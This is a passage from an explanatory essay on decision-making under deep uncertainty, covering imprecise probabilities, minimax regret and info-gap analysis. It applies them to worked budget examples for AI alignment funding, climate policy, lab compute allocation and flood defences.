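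A funder could make the same mistake with grants. Suppose a donor offers to replace $1 million of the funder's operational money with $2 million for alignment. This is a bad deal if p is below 0.15%, so maximality allows the funder to refuse. Later, another donor offers to replace $1 million of alignment money with $2 million for operations. This is a bad deal if p is above 0.6%, so the funder may refuse again. Accepting both offers would have added $1 million to each side of the budget. Any funder with a single value of p would have accepted at least one.

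The obvious reply is to choose a plan for the whole year. "Accept both" is better than "refuse both" under every p, so maximality rules out refusing both. Elga anticipates this reply and objects that it makes the second decision depend on the first. The first offer, once expired, has no effect on what the second would achieve, so it is hard to see why a funder who refused the first must accept the second, when a funder who never received the first would be free to refuse. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele answer in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that Elga asks too much of a rational person, and that someone with a set of probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

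For an organisation, planning is probably an adequate reply, because budgets are plans and boards expect later decisions to respect earlier ones, but it does not help with offers that nobody foresaw. The objection is also weaker against some rules. A funder who applies maximin to remaining loss would judge both offers at p = 2%, accept the alignment money and refuse the other offer, just as someone certain of 2% would. That funder is consistent, but only because they are in effect using a single, extreme probability again.

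Learning something can also make a set of probabilities wider, a problem called *dilation*. Suppose the chance that a certain model has a hidden fault could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. An auditor who knows whether the fault exists tosses a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, she reports the truth, and if it lands tails, she reports the opposite. Before the report, the chance of heads is exactly one half. If she reports a fault, the coin landed heads only if the fault is real, so the chance of heads equals the chance of a fault, which is anywhere from 10% to 90%. If she reports no fault, the same range applies. The listener therefore knows in advance that either report will replace a precise probability with a wide range.

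This can make free information look harmful. Before the report, someone offered a $40 ticket that pays $100 on heads would expect to gain $10 by buying it. After the report, a person using maximin would refuse the ticket, because its expected loss is $30 if the chance of heads is 10%. That person would therefore pay to delay the report until after buying the ticket. Someone who maximises expected value with a single probability never has a reason to pay to avoid free information.

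The philosopher James Joyce defends the wider set in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). The report links how the coin landed to whether the model has a fault, and nobody knows much about the fault. On this view, the wider set correctly reflects that the listener can no longer treat the coin as an ordinary one. That seems right as an account of the evidence, but the listener still loses out by refusing a good bet. Committing to buy the ticket before the report prevents this, so planning ahead helps here as well. A funder should likewise decide how it will respond to an audit before it reads the result.

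Indecision is a more common problem in practice. If no split is better under every p, the funder has no guidance, and the money may stay where it is. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) that people keep the status quo unless some alternative is better under every probability in the set. Under this rule, a regulator in the example budget that spends everything on operations could defend that choice indefinitely, and so could one that spends everything on alignment. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, favors staying with expected value: "do your best with probabilities and values".

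Broome's advice produces a decision, but the uniform and log-uniform spreads are both reasonable ways to follow it, and with diminishing returns they lead to quite different budgets. Heal and Millner think that reasonable people can disagree about whether aversion to ambiguity is a mistake or a sensible response to poor information. A funder who sides with the critics of expected value still has to say how it will choose among the remaining splits. It should do so before looking at which one it prefers, because otherwise it can use the width of the set to justify any budget it likes.

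## Choosing the split with the smallest possible regret

A funder that cannot settle on one value of p can still calculate how much it might lose by guessing wrong. An option's *regret* in a given state of the world is how much less it achieves than the best option in that state. Under *minimax regret*, the funder chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Savage proposed this rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), three years before he published his axioms for expected utility.

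In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, the economist Charles Manski (2009) illustrates the rule with an invented disease, x-pox, which infects everyone and kills anyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments. They know that exactly one works, but not which, and giving a patient both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half are certain to survive. The largest possible regret is the loss of the entire population under the first plan and half of it under the second, so minimax regret chooses the even split. Someone who thought the two treatments equally likely to work and cared only about the expected number of survivors would be indifferent between the plans. Manski thinks a reasonable person could defend either.

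### Deriving the split

With constant returns, maximizing expected value means spending the whole budget on either well-measured harms or catastrophic risks. Using minimax regret can mean dividing the budget, because each dollar moved between them reduces the possible loss in one state of the world and increases it in another.

Manski derives a formula for the case where one option is familiar and the other is new. Suppose each dollar does a known amount of good, W, in the familiar option, and somewhere between L and U in the new one, where L is less than W and U is more. Let δ be the share of the budget that goes to the new option. If the new option turns out as well as it could, the funder regrets every dollar it kept in the familiar one:

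(U − W) × (1 − δ).

If the new option turns out as badly as it could, the funder regrets every dollar it moved:

(W − L) × δ.

The first quantity falls as δ rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Solving for δ gives

δ = (U − W) / (U − L).

In the example budget, operational spending is the familiar option, with W = 3. Alignment spending averts between $0.1 million and $20 million per million dollars, so L = 0.1 and U = 20. If the funder puts y million dollars into alignment, its regret in millions of dollars is 17 × (100 − y) when p is 2% and 2.9 × y when p is 0.01%. The two regrets are equal at y = 85.4.

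| Alignment budget | Regret if p = 0.01% | Regret if p = 2% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $1,700 million | $1,700 million |
| $50 million | $145 million | $850 million | $850 million |
| $85.4 million | $248 million | $248 million | $248 million |
| $100 million | $290 million | $0 | $290 million |

Regret is largest at one or both ends of the range for p, because a wrong choice matters less as p approaches the break-even point of 0.3%.

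Splitting the budget cuts the largest regret by about 15% here compared with putting everything into alignment, which is a smaller reduction than in x-pox. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula: if the largest regrets of the two undivided choices are M₁ and M₂, the best split reduces the largest regret to M₁M₂/(M₁ + M₂). This is half of either regret when the two are equal, as in x-pox, but only slightly below the smaller one when one is much larger than the other.

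The formula also gives equal weight to a wasted grant and a missed opportunity of the same size. Manski notes that decision-makers commonly stay with the familiar option until they have considerable evidence for the new one, which treats the wasted grant as worse, and he sees no intrinsic reason for doing so. A funder that demands proof before it spends anything on alignment is also treating the wasted grant as worse, perhaps without noticing.

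Some people object to dividing treatments among patients because equals should receive equal treatment. Manski replies that every patient has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, although he accepts that they are treated unequally afterwards. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a safety budget, because the funder divides money between kinds of work.

### What the rule fixes

Maximin, the worst-case rule, gave opposite answers in the example depending on whether the funder counted the loss that remained or the harm it averted. Minimax regret gives the same answer either way because it compares options within a single state, so any loss that no budget could prevent cancels out.

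*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) makes a similar point about electricity planning in Britain. If homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure however many power stations it builds. A planner who looked only at the highest total cost could choose power stations to suit the hydrogen scenario, even if the choice made almost no difference there. The paper also compares the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when the planner minimised the worst cost and 0.329 when the planner minimised the worst regret, a small improvement achieved without using any probabilities. A public body may also like a fixed procedure because it makes it harder for losing bidders to allege favouritism.

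Minimax regret also responds much less than maximin to doubt about whether alignment research works. If the research might achieve nothing, L falls from 0.1 to 0. Maximin then moves the whole budget to operations, while minimax regret lowers the alignment share only from 85.4% to 85%. Minimax regret therefore protects the funder from dismissing a valuable programme because it is unproven, but evidence of failure hardly changes the split unless it lowers the best case.

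### The top of the range

The formula needs no probabilities, but it does need bounds, and in the example the upper one largely determines the answer.

| Highest possible p | Alignment budget, constant returns | Largest regret, constant returns | Alignment budget, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $85.4 million | $248 million | $75 million |
| 1% | $70.7 million | $205 million | $56 million |
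| 0.5% | $40.8 million | $118 million | $33 million |

The lower bound matters much less. Raising it tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, increases the alignment budget only from $85.4 million to $89.5 million. Each million dollars of operational spending averts $3 million in harm, which limits how much the funder can regret moving money away from it. The possible gain from alignment spending keeps growing with p.

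This is still steadier than maximizing expected value, where the same cut from 2% to 1% could shift the whole $100 million instead of about $15 million. But the funder still has to justify an upper limit on p, and the record of years without a catastrophe is far too short to establish it.

Anderson and Zachary prove that this dependence on a few scenarios is general. When a planner chooses n quantities that can vary continuously, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax answer. The example has one such quantity, the alignment budget, and two scenarios determine the answer. The other values of p in the range don't affect it, even if nearly all the evidence points to a p of 0.1%. In their view, planners who adopt the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

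Large stakes have the same effect as a high ceiling. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the formula gives alignment 99% of the budget. As the stakes grow without limit, the share approaches 100%, so minimax regret does not solve the problem of tiny probabilities and enormous values.

The answer also depends on what the funder treats as a state of the world. The calculation above uses values of p as the states and compares expected harms within each. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski 2019) describes this kind of hybrid, which averages where probabilities are available and guards against the worst case where they are not. A funder that used actual outcomes as states would have to include one in which a catastrophe is coming and only the full $100 million would stop it. Spending any less on alignment would then mean a regret of nearly $10 trillion,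 so the rule would put everything there. The hybrid is more sensible here, but the definition of regret doesn't require it.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, accepts that the list of states is subjective and argues that it should rest on credible theory and data. He concedes that decision theory cannot help with possibilities that nobody has thought to list. When no option is best in every state, he claims only that a choice is "reasonable", not that it is optimal. A funder could therefore use the rule to defend $85.4 million as a reasonable response to a range of 0.01% to 2%, but would still need a separate argument for the 2%.

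Manski prefers to reduce the dependence on bounds by learning from the first allocation and recalculating. In his example, pupils under an existing school curriculum complete an average of 2.7 of the four years of high school. A new preparatory programme could produce any average from 0 to 4, so the formula gives it to (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of pupils. After a year, 90% of those pupils have passed their first grade, so the programme's average must be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share for the next group rises to 40%. The share then rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100% as the results show that the programme is better.

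Alignment funding would not produce this kind of evidence. A year without a catastrophe would leave the range for p almost unchanged, so the split would also stay almost the same. If a grant had prevented a catastrophe, nobody would see it.

### Regret across a hundred climate models

Climate economists have more to work with, because they have many published models that disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of those models into 100 structures. The structures differ in how the population and economy grow, how the climate responds to emissions, how much it costs to cut emissions and how much damage warming does.

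For each structure, Rennels and colleagues calculated the path of emission cuts that would maximise expected welfare if that structure were correct, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They then tested every policy in every structure, a total of 10,000 combinations, and measured how far it fell short of the policy designed for that structure. By this measure, the best policy was the one whose largest shortfall was smallest.

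The winning policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% do not reach net zero until after 2100. The policy that maximises expected welfare when all 100 structures are equally probable takes nearly thirty years longer than the winning policy. Under the winning policy, warming peaks between 1.8°C and 2.6°C, depending on the structure. Across all combinations of policy and structure, it peaks as high as 5°C.

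The reason is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much produces roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases are mostly structures in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth. They play the same role as p = 2% in the example budget. A planner who thought them implausible would have much less reason to hurry.

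It is unclear how much of the thirty-year difference comes from aversion to large regrets. Rennels and colleagues also ranked the candidates by average regret, and the policy with the lowest average also reaches zero emissions in 2050. But Anderson and Zachary point out that minimising expected regret is equivalent to minimising expected cost, so the lowest average regret should belong to the slower, equal-probability policy. The mismatch may arise because the slower policy was not among the 100 candidates, or because the study measures regret and welfare on different scales.

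Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they had few estimates of the cost of cutting emissions to choose from, left out climate tipping points, and did not model policymakers changing course as they learn. The shortage of cost estimates could affect the result most, because a wider range might include futures in which rapid cuts are very expensive. An alignment funder copying the method would have a more basic problem, because there is no comparable collection of quantitative models of how misalignment leads to catastrophe.

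### Committing a laboratory's compute

Gan uses minimax regret to divide a laboratory's computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. A regulator must fix the shares before it knows how well safety research works, and they stay the same throughout a "takeoff period" of rapid AI progress, which lasts 18 months if nobody slows it down.

The model allows for 13 possible safety technologies. In some, safety research is less productive than in the baseline, or its results only partly carry over to stronger models. In others, danger continues after the takeoff period, or safety work also speeds up capability research, which Gan calls spillover. For every combination of shares on a fine grid, Gan calculates the probability of catastrophe under each technology and compares it with the lowest probability a regulator who knew the technology could have achieved. Among the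 combinations that stay within set limits on lost customer service and delay under all 13 technologies, the regulator picks the one whose largest excess over that lowest probability is smallest.

The starting allocation gives 50% of compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan assumes that this allocation carries a 75% chance of catastrophe under the baseline technology, a figure borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's alternative figure of 25% is also an assumption. The table shows the rules chosen when customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period.

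| After the takeoff period, can customers use the compute freed from capability research? | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 5.90 percentage points |
| No | 41% | 14% | 45% | 4.86 percentage points |

The safety share is almost the same in both cases and nearly three times its starting level. For the ten technologies without spillover, committing early adds at most 0.15 points to the probability of catastrophe. Almost all the regret comes from spillover, because a regulator who knew about it could fit more safety research within the same limits. So in this model, uncertainty about the productivity of safety research is a poor reason to delay a commitment.

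A rule can have a small regret and still lead to a bad outcome. In one technology where danger continues after the takeoff period, the first rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe but has zero regret, because no other permitted rule would do better. Gan notes that differences in probability shrink as catastrophe approaches certainty, so minimizing regret gives little weight to the most dangerous cases. All 13 technologies share the same assumptions about how dangerous AI would be without protection, so the results apply to a regulator who is unsure about the remedy but don't help one who is unsure how large the danger is.

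### When an unused option changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones, even if nobody chooses the new option. Suppose someone proposes a third use for the example budget, paying firms to withdraw useful AI products. Each $1 million spent this way averts $22 million of harm if p is 2%, but does $5 million more harm than good if p is 0.01%, because people lose products that were never dangerous. The best possible result at p = 2% rises from $2,000 million to $2,200 million. Regret at p = 2% therefore rises to 1,900 − 17y, while regret at p = 0.01% is still 2.9y, and the two are equal at y = 95.5. The withdrawal programme gets no money, but listing it as an option moves $10 million from operations to alignment.

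If the programme averted $22.9 million instead of $22 million, alignment would receive the entire budget. This agrees with *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments* (Stoye, 2007), which shows that minimax regret always divides the budget between two options when it is unclear which is better, but may put everything on one when there are three or more.

Minimising regret can change which of two options someone prefers when a third becomes unavailable. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who minimises regret and is indifferent among three of her four actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other, so no fixed ranking of the actions could describe her choices. Expected value and maximin do not have this problem, because each gives an option a score that does not depend on what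 else is available.

Comparing options in pairs can even lead in a circle. Suppose three projects avert the following amounts of harm, in millions of dollars.

| Project | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If only X and Y are available, choosing X risks a regret of $3 million and Y risks $2 million, so a board following the rule would choose Y. By the same reasoning, it would choose Z over Y and X over Z. If the board voted on two projects at a time, it could end up funding whichever one it considered last.

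Defenders of the rule reply that only certain additions matter. Anderson and Zachary describe a set of axioms, due to Stoye, that together imply minimax regret. Under one of them, a new option cannot change the choice among the old ones if, in every state, some existing option does at least as well. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on a similar condition. *Maximin Safety* (2015) infers that minimax regret is immune to the "decoy effect", in which a plainly inferior product makes a similar one look more attractive. An advocate therefore cannot shift the example budget by proposing something useless. The withdrawal programme shifts it only because it would be the best use of money if p were 2%.

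There is a convincing case that such a programme is relevant if the funder could really carry it out, because it shows how much harm the funder could have prevented. The case is much weaker if the programme is illegal or no government would allow it, because a funder has no reason to regret failing to do something impossible.

The reply also leaves room for manipulation. Anderson and Zachary warn that when a planner chooses among projects from several firms, a firm may be able to influence the result through the options it submits. Alignment advocates could likewise raise their share by proposing drastic measures that look excellent at p = 2%, and their opponents could propose measures that look excellent at p = 0.01%. A funder can limit this by fixing the list of options before anyone calculates regrets and admitting only programmes it could and would run. It should also repeat the calculation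 without each unfunded option in turn, and ask for a better justification if the split changes much.

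## Measuring how wrong the best estimate can be: info-gap analysis

Minimax regret requires an upper limit on p. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis for people who cannot justify such a limit. They start from their best estimate, state the result they need, and calculate how wrong the estimate could be before each option fails to deliver that result. An *info-gap* (information gap) is the difference between what someone knows and what they would need to know to decide reliably.

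Someone using info-gap analysis looks for an option that reliably does well enough, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". Ben-Haim, in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), argues that the option with the best predicted result is a poor choice when the prediction may be badly wrong. He thinks this also applies to probabilities, especially those of rare events.

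### From a loaded beam to a budget

Info-gap analysis grew out of work on the reliability of mechanical structures, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) introduces it with a beam supported at each end. An engineer has estimated the load on each metre of the beam but does not know how far the true load might differ from the estimate.

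Let ũ be the best estimate of the unknown load u, and let h be the size of the error. The set U(h) contains every load within h of the estimate:

U(h) = all u for which |u − ũ| ≤ h.

When h is zero, the set contains only the estimate. Each larger h gives a set that contains all the smaller sets. The engineer does not know the true load or how large h must be for the set to include it. The model does not rank loads by probability and has no upper limit on h.

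The engineer also needs a formula for the outcome and a requirement that the outcome must meet. In the simplest case the estimated load is the same along the whole beam, which has length L. The greatest bending moment (the turning force that bends the beam) for any load in U(h) is then (ũ + h)L²/8. The beam is safe if this is no more than M, the greatest moment it can bear. Setting the two equal and solving for h gives

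ĥ = 8M/L² − ũ.

Suppose the beam is 4 metres long and can bear 10,000 newton-metres, and the estimated load is 3,000 newtons per metre. Then ĥ is 2,000 newtons per metre, so the beam holds as long as the load nowhere exceeds the estimate by more than that.

The *info-gap robustness* of an option is the largest error in the best estimate at which the option still meets a stated requirement. If R(q, u) is the result of option q when the true value is u, and r is the lowest acceptable result, then

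ĥ(q, r) = the largest h for which R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(h).

A more demanding requirement leaves less room for error, and requiring exactly the performance that the best estimate predicts leaves none. A beam that could bear only 6,000 newton-metres would hold under the estimated load but might fail under anything heavier. A funder that promises its trustees the forecast result also has no room for error. As the flood engineer Jim Hall pointed out in *Robust Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2010), extra robustness usually means accepting a worse result than the best one available.

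### The example budget

Suppose the funder's best estimate of p is 1%, and let h be the error as a fraction of that estimate. At an error of h, p can be anywhere from 1% × (1 − h) to 1% × (1 + h). If the funder puts y million dollars into alignment, the harm averted is 300 + y(1,000p − 3) million dollars. This is smallest at the lowest p in the set, where it equals

300 + y × (7 − 10h).

The table shows how large an error each split tolerates before it falls short of the requirement.

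| Harm the funder must avert | All operations | Even split | All alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Any error | 80% | 75% |
| $300 million | Any error | 70% | 70% |
| $500 million | Falls short at any p | 30% | 50% |
| $900 million | Falls short at any p | Falls short even at p = 1% | 10% |

If the funder needs $500 million, spending everything on alignment is the most robust choice, because it meets the requirement as long as p is at least 0.5%. An even split meets it only if p is at least 0.7%. If the funder needs only $250 million, an even split tolerates a larger error in the estimate of p than spending everything on alignment does. Any split that puts at most about $16.7 million into alignment meets this lower requirement whatever p is.

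The order reverses at a requirement of $300 million, the amount operational spending can achieve with certainty. At that requirement, the even split and all-alignment both tolerate a 70% error, which lowers p to the break-even point of 0.3%. Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an "innovation dilemma" because the newer option looks better but is much less certain. He advises keeping the familiar option if it reliably meets the need and changing if it does not.

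This advice is only as sound as the requirement it is based on. In Ben-Haim's examples, the requirement comes from outside the analysis, as when a regulator demands a failure rate below one in a million a year. A funder with $100 million has no obvious reason to require $500 million of averted harm rather than $250 million, yet the choice between them changes where most of the budget goes. Trustees who want a particular split could pick the requirement that produces it.

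Some requirements cannot be met with this budget. If a regulator insisted on an annual probability of catastrophe below 0.1% and the estimate were 1%, no split would meet the requirement, because even the full $100 million lowers p only to 0.99%. Every option would therefore have zero robustness. The regulator would then know that it needs a much larger budget or a different kind of measure, and that arguing about the split is pointless.

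If the best estimate is instead 0.1%, the harm averted in the worst case becomes 300 − y × (2 + h), so every dollar moved to alignment lowers it. All-operations is certain to meet any requirement up to $300 million, and no split is expected to meet a higher one. All-operations is therefore at least as good as every other split for every requirement. Two funders with the same method and the same caution can choose splits at opposite extremes because one started from 1% and the other from 0.1%.

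With diminishing returns, info-gap selects mixed budgets. Suppose returns follow the square-root pattern used earlier, scaled so that all-operations still averts $300 million and all-alignment still averts $1,000 million at p = 1%. For a requirement of r million dollars, where r is at least 300, the most robust share for alignment is

1 − (300/r)².

Lowering the requirement from $500 million to $350 million reduces alignment funding from $64 million to about $27 million and raises the tolerable error in the best estimate from 60% to 82%.

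The calculation so far assumes the effect of alignment spending is known. If the estimates of p and that effect could both be too high by the same fraction, the errors multiply. With constant returns and a requirement of $500 million, all-alignment then meets the requirement only if the error in each estimate is at most 29%, and the even split only if it is at most 16%. All-alignment still ranks first, but it no longer looks very safe.

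As with maximin, the answer can change when the funder counts remaining loss instead of harm averted, because a high p is then the bad case. If p is estimated at 0.1%, a funder that wants to keep the yearly loss below $20 billion should choose operations, but one that would accept $50 billion should choose alignment. The margins are tiny because the budget is so small compared with the possible loss. Under the $50 billion limit, spending everything on operations keeps the loss acceptable up to a p of 0.5%, and spending everything on alignment does so up to 0.502%.

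### Room for good surprises

The estimate may also be wrong in a helpful direction. Ben-Haim's companion measure, *opportuneness*, is the smallest error at which a much better result than expected becomes possible. For a hoped-for result w,

β̂(q, w) = the smallest h for which R(q, u) ≥ w for at least one u in U(h).

A low figure is better because it means a small surprise could be enough. Suppose the funder with an estimate of 1% would consider $1,500 million of averted harm a windfall. All-alignment could reach that with a 50% error, at p = 1.5%. An even split would need a 170% error, at p = 2.7%, which is above the example's range. All-operations could never reach it.

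It would be odd to hope for the windfall, since alignment spending averts more harm only when the world is more dangerous, as it would be if p were 1.5%. The measure still helps show which split would do the most good if the danger proved greater than expected.

Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to choose between options that are about equally robust. For a requirement of $250 million, every split with up to $16.7 million in alignment is perfectly robust, and spending the full $16.7 million gives the best chance of a windfall. That split averts $417 million of harm if the estimate is right and never less than $250 million. The funder decides how much of the reliable $300 million it is willing to risk, then spends as much on alignment as that limit allows. This is probably the most practical form of the method for a cautious organisation, and the split would be the same if the estimate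 were 0.5% or 2%.

### Choosing flood defences

Flood engineers took up info-gap because they have to plan for floods larger than any in their records. *Convex analysis of flood inundation model uncertainties and info-gap flood management decisions* (Hine and Hall, 2006) introduced the method to their field. Several settings of a river model can each describe a flood acceptably, so there is little reason to trust one "best" setting. Hine and Hall used a simple river example in which the energy the water loses as it flows limits how far the settings can vary. They chose a plan by weighing its robustness against its opportuneness.

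Hine and Hall went further in *Information-gap analysis of flood model uncertainties and regional frequency analysis* (2010), which covers two uncertain quantities. The first is how far a given flood would spread, which they studied in a simplified uniform channel and then in a more realistic two-dimensional model. The second is how much water a rare flood would bring to sites in the catchment of the River Trent in England, which engineers estimate by pooling records from rivers that behave alike. Hine and Hall used ordinary statistics for the natural variation in floods and nested sets for doubt about the statistical model itself. They extended the analysis to rivers with no gauges, where that doubt is greatest, and finally combined the uncertainties about flood spread and flood size in one flood management decision. The paper shows that one robustness calculation can handle both, but it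 does not establish that planners who use the method build better defences.

Hall and Hamish Harvey applied info-gap to a choice among flood defence options in *Decision making under severe uncertainty for flood risk management* (2009). They traced how the range of possible results for each option widened as the assumed error grew, whereas a standard appraisal would give each option a single figure and rank them. They also included options to wait for better knowledge before committing, so planners could compare waiting with building now. They presented the results as a way to improve the model, refine the options or justify a choice when no clear ranking exists.

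*Info-gap assessment of cost-effectiveness for flood-mitigation scenarios* (Bokhove, 2025) examines Haigh Beck, a stream in Bradford, England, that floods nearby homes about once in 15 years. New walls keep the River Aire out but trap the stream behind them. The paper estimates that a one-in-50-year flood would leave 9,600 cubic metres of excess water and compares two ways to store it.

| | Canal scheme | Embankment and playing fields |
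|---|---|---|
| Where the water goes | Into a nearby canal through an automated gate | 40% behind an upstream embankment, 60% onto playing fields |
| Basic cost | £500,000, plus £400,000 to separate a sewer overflow from the stream | £785,000 |
| Possible extra cost | About £70,000 | About £200,000 for each part |
| Other benefits | Cleaner water, help in droughts, wildlife, spare storage for a changing climate | None counted |

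The possible extra costs and their probabilities are uncertain. Bokhove derived the canal's £70,000 from the £1.7 million repair bill for an earlier breach. The canal scheme costs about £125,000 more at the best estimates, but it can be more robust than the other scheme. If the other scheme's cost were known exactly, the two would be level when the canal's unpriced benefits were worth £2,500 a year for 50 years. Bokhove leaves the town's decision-makers to judge whether the benefits are worth that much.

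The £2,500 is £125,000 divided by 50, so an ordinary break-even calculation would also produce it. Info-gap adds something only when both sets of costs are uncertain, because then it shows how large the errors must be before the more expensive scheme becomes the safer one. Likewise, in the example budget, info-gap measures how far the funder's estimate is from the break-even point.

Other studies have found that the ranking of options can change as the assumed error grows. Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan compared ways to secure water supplies in England and found that some options did worse than others at small errors but better at large ones, according to Technion's *Water Resource Engineering*. The standard English planning method would have missed this reversal because it allowed for only one point in the range of possible errors. In *Decision analysis for robust long-term flood management*,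 Mavrova-Guirguinova, Mancheva and Pencheva (2023) used both probabilistic net present values and info-gap robustness to examine three flood defence options for a settlement in northern Bulgaria up to 2050. They concluded that planners should use several methods with different data and assumptions, because uncertainty about the future climate could dramatically change the choice.

### Whether info-gap is maximin

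Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised info-gap since 2006. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he first disputes Ben-Haim's claim that info-gap is radically different from earlier theories. He proves that it is a special case of maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed decades before.

In the proof, the funder chooses the error h as well as the split. The payoff is h if the split meets the requirement at every p in U(h), and zero otherwise. If the requirement is $500 million, choosing all-alignment with an error of 50% gives a payoff of 50%, but choosing it with an error of 51% gives zero. Maximin selects the split and error with the highest guaranteed payoff, which is the info-gap answer.

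Ben-Haim replies that the two methods answer different questions. Maximin is used to find how bad the worst case is, so its user must be able to say what that case is. Info-gap is used to find how wrong a model can be while the outcome stays acceptable, which requires no limit on the error. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* treats these limits as part of the definition of probability, not as knowledge about the event.

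The example supports part of each position. The methods can disagree in practice, since ordinary maximin, applied to harm averted over the full range of p, puts everything into operations, whereas info-gap with a requirement of $500 million puts everything into alignment. But if the funder applies maximin with the error fixed at 50%, the worst-case harm averted is 300 + 2y, which reaches its maximum of $500 million when everything goes to alignment. With the error fixed at 80%, it is 300 − y, and maximin selects operations. This version of maximin uses the same formula as info-gap, but it fixes the error and finds the best guaranteed result, whereas info-gap fixes the required result and finds the largest tolerable error.

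Sniedovich is therefore right about the mathematics, and anyone who rejects worst-case reasoning should be wary of info-gap too. Ben-Haim's version can still be easier to use, because a funder may know what outcome it needs better than it knows how wrong its estimate might be. This is often true for flood defences, since a town can decide how much damage it could tolerate. It is much less clear for alignment, where the funder has to invent the requirement.

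### Searching near a poor estimate

Sniedovich's second criticism is more damaging. Ben-Haim offers the theory for severe uncertainty, under which he says the estimate is "likely to be substantially wrong". Yet a user of info-gap starts at that estimate and examines larger and larger errors only until the requirement fails. Sniedovich proves that the robustness would be the same whether the full range of possibilities extended slightly past the errors examined or without limit. In *Review 2-2022* (2022) he adds that engineers have long used the same quantity, under the name "radius of stability", to study small disturbances.

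His portfolio example shows how much the most robust choice can depend on the initial estimates. An investor divides money between two securities and needs a final value of 10 for each unit invested. The most robust portfolio has 60% in the first security if the best estimates of their values are 16 and 14, 50% if they are 20 and 20, and 100% if they are 20 and 10. When all three pairs of estimates are little more than guesses, the investor has no reason to prefer one of these portfolios to the others.

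Some users of the method have tried to justify starting the analysis at the best estimate. Hall and Harvey assumed that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. Sniedovich objects in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) that this contradicts a theory meant to work without likelihoods, and that the true value could still easily be far from the estimate. Hine and Hall assumed in their 2010 paper that the true value would "to some extent be clustered" around a central estimate, over an unknown distance. Sniedovich's 2010 review of that paper quotes a report for England's Environment Agency that called it apparently "paradoxical" to rely on knowing the most likely future when uncertainty is severe.

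The assumption is reasonable for many rivers, because similar rivers tend to flood in similar ways and engineers can check the estimate against gauges. A funder has no similar support for setting p at 1%, because published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe do not cluster closely around any figure.

Ben-Haim replies that an analysis that starts from a model can reach conclusions that hold far from it. How far from the estimate the user can trust an option depends on how much error the option tolerates, which may be a little or a great deal. The analyst has to judge whether it is enough. This reply is fair when the tolerated error is large. For example, the split with $16.7 million in alignment averts at least $250 million at every possible p, so no error in the estimate of p could make it miss that requirement.

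For the more ambitious requirement, Ben-Haim's test counts against the recommended option. All-alignment tolerates a 50% error in an estimate of 1%, so p can be as low as half the estimate, but the bottom of the funder's range is a hundredth of it. Even an 80% error is only a fivefold reduction, to 0.2%. Under the log-uniform spread used earlier, which treats each order of magnitude alike, there is a 57% chance that p is lower than that. A funder unsure of the order of magnitude should measure errors as ratios, because percentages make the tolerance look larger than it is.

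Ben-Haim also argues that the most robust option is often the one most likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. This holds in the example, where all-alignment averts $500 million whenever p is at least 0.5%, while the even split needs p to be at least 0.7%. All-alignment is therefore at least as likely to reach that target under any spread of belief about p. The most robust option can still be unlikely to succeed, however. Under the log-uniform spread, the chance of averting $500 million is 26% for all-alignment and 20% for the even split.

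The same reasoning limits Sniedovich's objection. Alignment spending averts more harm when p is higher, so each split has one threshold value of p above which it meets the requirement. The split with the lowest threshold is the most robust for any estimate above that threshold. The estimate affects the margin and which requirements seem achievable, but not how the splits rank for a given requirement. The funder could even leave out the estimate and report the thresholds, which would show its trustees what they would have to believe about p to support each split.

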